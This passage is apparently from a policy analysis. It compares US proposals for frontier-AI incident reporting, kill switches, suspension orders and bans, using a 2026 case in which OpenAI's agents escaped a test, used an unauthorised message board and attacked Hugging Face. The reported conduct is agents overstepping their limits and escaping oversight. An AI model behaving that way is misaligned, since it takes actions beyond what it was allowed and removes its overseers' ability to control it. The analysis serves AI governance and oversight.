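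These powers are of little use if a developer can't shut down its own system. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill introduced in July, would require developers to maintain ways to do so, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on Monday 20 July 2026. The table counts from that day as if each proposal had already been in force. It shows what an authority would have held after 72 hours (23 July), four business days (24 July) and 15 days (4 August), and at the end of the quarter (30 September).

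| Proposal | Triggered on 20 July? | 23 July | 24 July | 4 August | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No, because OpenAI planned no release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Access to Astra, a different model |
| ARI blueprint | Yes for the incident report; probably not for the material-change filing | Incident report, if "prompt" means three days | No further filing due | Possibly first results of an examination | Probably the April–June automation filing |
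| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Incident report, if the deadline is 72 hours | No further report due | No further report due | Possibly the verifier's findings |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably for the developer's report; not for the evaluator's | Incident report, if the deadline is that short | No further report due | No further report due | Possibly an evaluator's findings |

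The executive order fails this test because it did not require OpenAI to explain what its agents had done. Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, so officials had probably examined a powerful OpenAI model by the end of the month, but that review would have happened even without the attack.

ARI's four-day filing probably would not have applied either, because it covers changes in how far a company has automated its research, and agents breaking out of a test would not necessarily change that. The incident report would therefore matter more on 24 July than the four-day filing.

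Listed companies must generally file quarterly accounts within 40 or 45 days. If regulators had set a 40-day limit for the quarterly AI filings, OpenAI's figures for April to June would have been due by 9 August and those for July to September by 9 November. The first filing would have covered the weeks in May when OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board. A very low rate of human review might have prompted questions, but only if the tests counted as automated research. The second filing, covering the attack itself, would have arrived more than a month after OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

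Under the FRONTIER Act, the forum post's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 23 July, while the earlier draft would have given OpenAI until 4 August. OpenAI publicly announced its role on 21 July, before either deadline, so a faster first notice would have gained little in this case. Officials lacked the full analysis, and none of the proposals appears to set a date for one. By comparison, European signatories of the Code of Practice must send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident.

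The broader definition of an incident might have made more difference than the deadline. If OpenAI had recognised after the outage on 5 July that it had lost control of its agents, a 72-hour report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack began. The state laws would not have required that report, because nobody was hurt. But the leaders who handled the outage did not have all the facts, so OpenAI might have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

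The evaluator's reporting period might have started much later. If an outside evaluator had needed until 26 August, when OpenAI published its full account, to decide that the risk was imminent, it would have had until 29 August to tell the Commerce Department. That was the day after OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run.

The three proposals would have given the government different powers to stop OpenAI from resuming. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the commerce secretary had issued a provisional order on 23 July, it could have lasted until 6 September. A 90-day final order starting then would have run until 5 December, well past both restarts. Under ARI's plan, an order issued the same day in July would have lapsed on 26 July unless the government had gone to court. Under Anthropic's draft, OpenAI could have continued until a judge ruled.

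All three would have required evidence of a danger much greater than the harm the attack had caused so far. Officials could have argued that agents able to break into one company might attack a hospital or a power grid next. OpenAI could have answered that it had already stopped the tests and suspended the riskiest work. Officials would have had a stronger case for an order just before the restart, when they could ask whether the repairs were good enough. Even then, reasonable doubt about the repairs might not have shown that a catastrophe was imminent.

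### A ban, a judge or no mandate

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. On 3 September they announced plans for a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance or can dominate humans. New rules or safeguards would not end the ban.

If such a system could escape control before its developer finished testing it, a report at release would come too late. A ban avoids that problem, but the government would still have to decide whether a model in training was approaching the forbidden level. It would need access to training plans and test results, so a ban would require earlier and more intrusive disclosure than any of the schedules above.

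Others want to slow down without a permanent ban. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. Under ARI's narrower proposal, a company would halt further development or deployment while it and the government disputed whether a safeguard was adequate.

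The case for involving a judge first is that officials may misuse the power to stop a model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary review could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the Tom's Hardware article that quotes him, notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company was suing over it. Anthropic had also lost the use of two models in June without first learning why. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in judicial approval, but it also has good reason to fear unexplained orders.

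Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so prior approval need not be slow. But the government would have to gather evidence about an unfamiliar technical danger while the model kept running, and much of that evidence would belong to the developer. The government could end up in a similar position to the managers at Davis-Besse, who wanted proof that they could get only by closing the plant.

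A rough calculation supports suspending a developer's work before a court reviews the case. If a three-day suspension costs the developer $60 million (an invented figure) and would prevent $1 billion of damage, the threshold for intervention in Anthropic's draft, it is worthwhile when the chance of that damage during the three days is above 6%. A danger that officials can honestly call imminent should usually pass that test. A long suspension would cost far more, so quick court review matters. ARI's plan combines immediate suspension with quick review better than Anthropic's, because it protects the public while the judge considers the evidence and requires the government to justify itself soon afterwards.

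The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent arbitrary intervention by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, because the government could have continued to rely on broader national security grounds. Anthropic's draft would rule out more of these other grounds for restricting a model.

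One of the two main arguments against new mandates is that delay helps China. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks argued in May that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies compared with Chinese ones. This is a serious argument against a long wait before release, especially if a Chinese rival could launch a similar model in the meantime. It is a weak argument against incident reports or quarterly filings, because a company can keep working while it sends them.

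Trump also doubts that the danger is real. On 14 September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and questioned why industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. The Decoder suggests they may do so because compulsory testing would favour large companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. That is a good reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but it doesn't justify ignoring the summer's breaches, which happened regardless of any prediction about superintelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the more limited argument that Congress should not rush AI legislation.

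Supporters of federal rules also disagree about how much power to leave the states. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would all override state laws on frontier AI to some extent. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws they want to displace. ARI would let states set stricter rules, and would excuse a developer from a state duty only if an equivalent federal duty was at least as protective. State laws already set deadlines, which is a reason to prefer ARI's approach at least until a federal office is ready to receive reports and act on them.

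### Leaks, overload and candour

Any authority that collects safety analyses becomes a target for thieves, because a full report might describe weaknesses the developer has not fixed or research worth billions to a competitor. The executive order therefore requires measures to protect confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and to guard against misconduct by insiders. ARI would keep filings secret, secure them according to their sensitivity and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. The FRONTIER Act would direct the under secretary to create a secure way to submit verifiers' assessments and would let developers redact what they publish.

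These measures reduce the danger but cannot remove it. Regulators could reduce it further by asking first for the facts they need to decide. For example, to decide whether OpenAI's tests should stop, officials needed to know that agents had reached the internet and could still do so, but they did not need the model's weights or instructions for repeating the escape.

Secrecy can also protect the government from scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. This was reasonable, because a company's secrets don't justify hiding the standard that officials apply to everyone. ARI's division between confidential filings and public summaries makes more sense than keeping both the results and the rules secret.

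A more practical worry is that the rules could require too much reporting. Industry critics attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A broad definition of an incident could also overwhelm officials with minor cases. By October, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

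The usual way to limit the number of filings is to cover only the largest developers. If six companies met ARI's thresholds, the government would receive 24 quarterly filings a year, far fewer than the 216 safety cases HSE received from the offshore oil industry. The FRONTIER Act has higher thresholds for its heaviest duties. The under secretary could raise those thresholds but not lower them, even though more efficient training may let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power. ARI would let its regulator adjust the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Limiting the number of companies would not reduce the number of incidents at each one, so officials would still need a quick way to separate urgent reports from the rest.

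Companies may write less, or look less hard for risks, if their reports can be used against them. To address this, ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". It would also protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith. Developers would still face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records. Anthropic's draft and ARI's plan would both protect whistleblowers, who can report what a company leaves out.

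ARI's protection is narrower than it sounds, because the regulator could still punish a company whose truthful report revealed that it had broken its own framework. That is probably right, since companies should not be able to escape punishment for any violation, however serious, just by reporting it. But a company searching its old records, as OpenAI did before it found the Medicare breach, would still risk punishment for what it found. A reduced penalty for incidents that a company finds and reports itself, similar to what Australia plans, would give companies more reason to keep looking.
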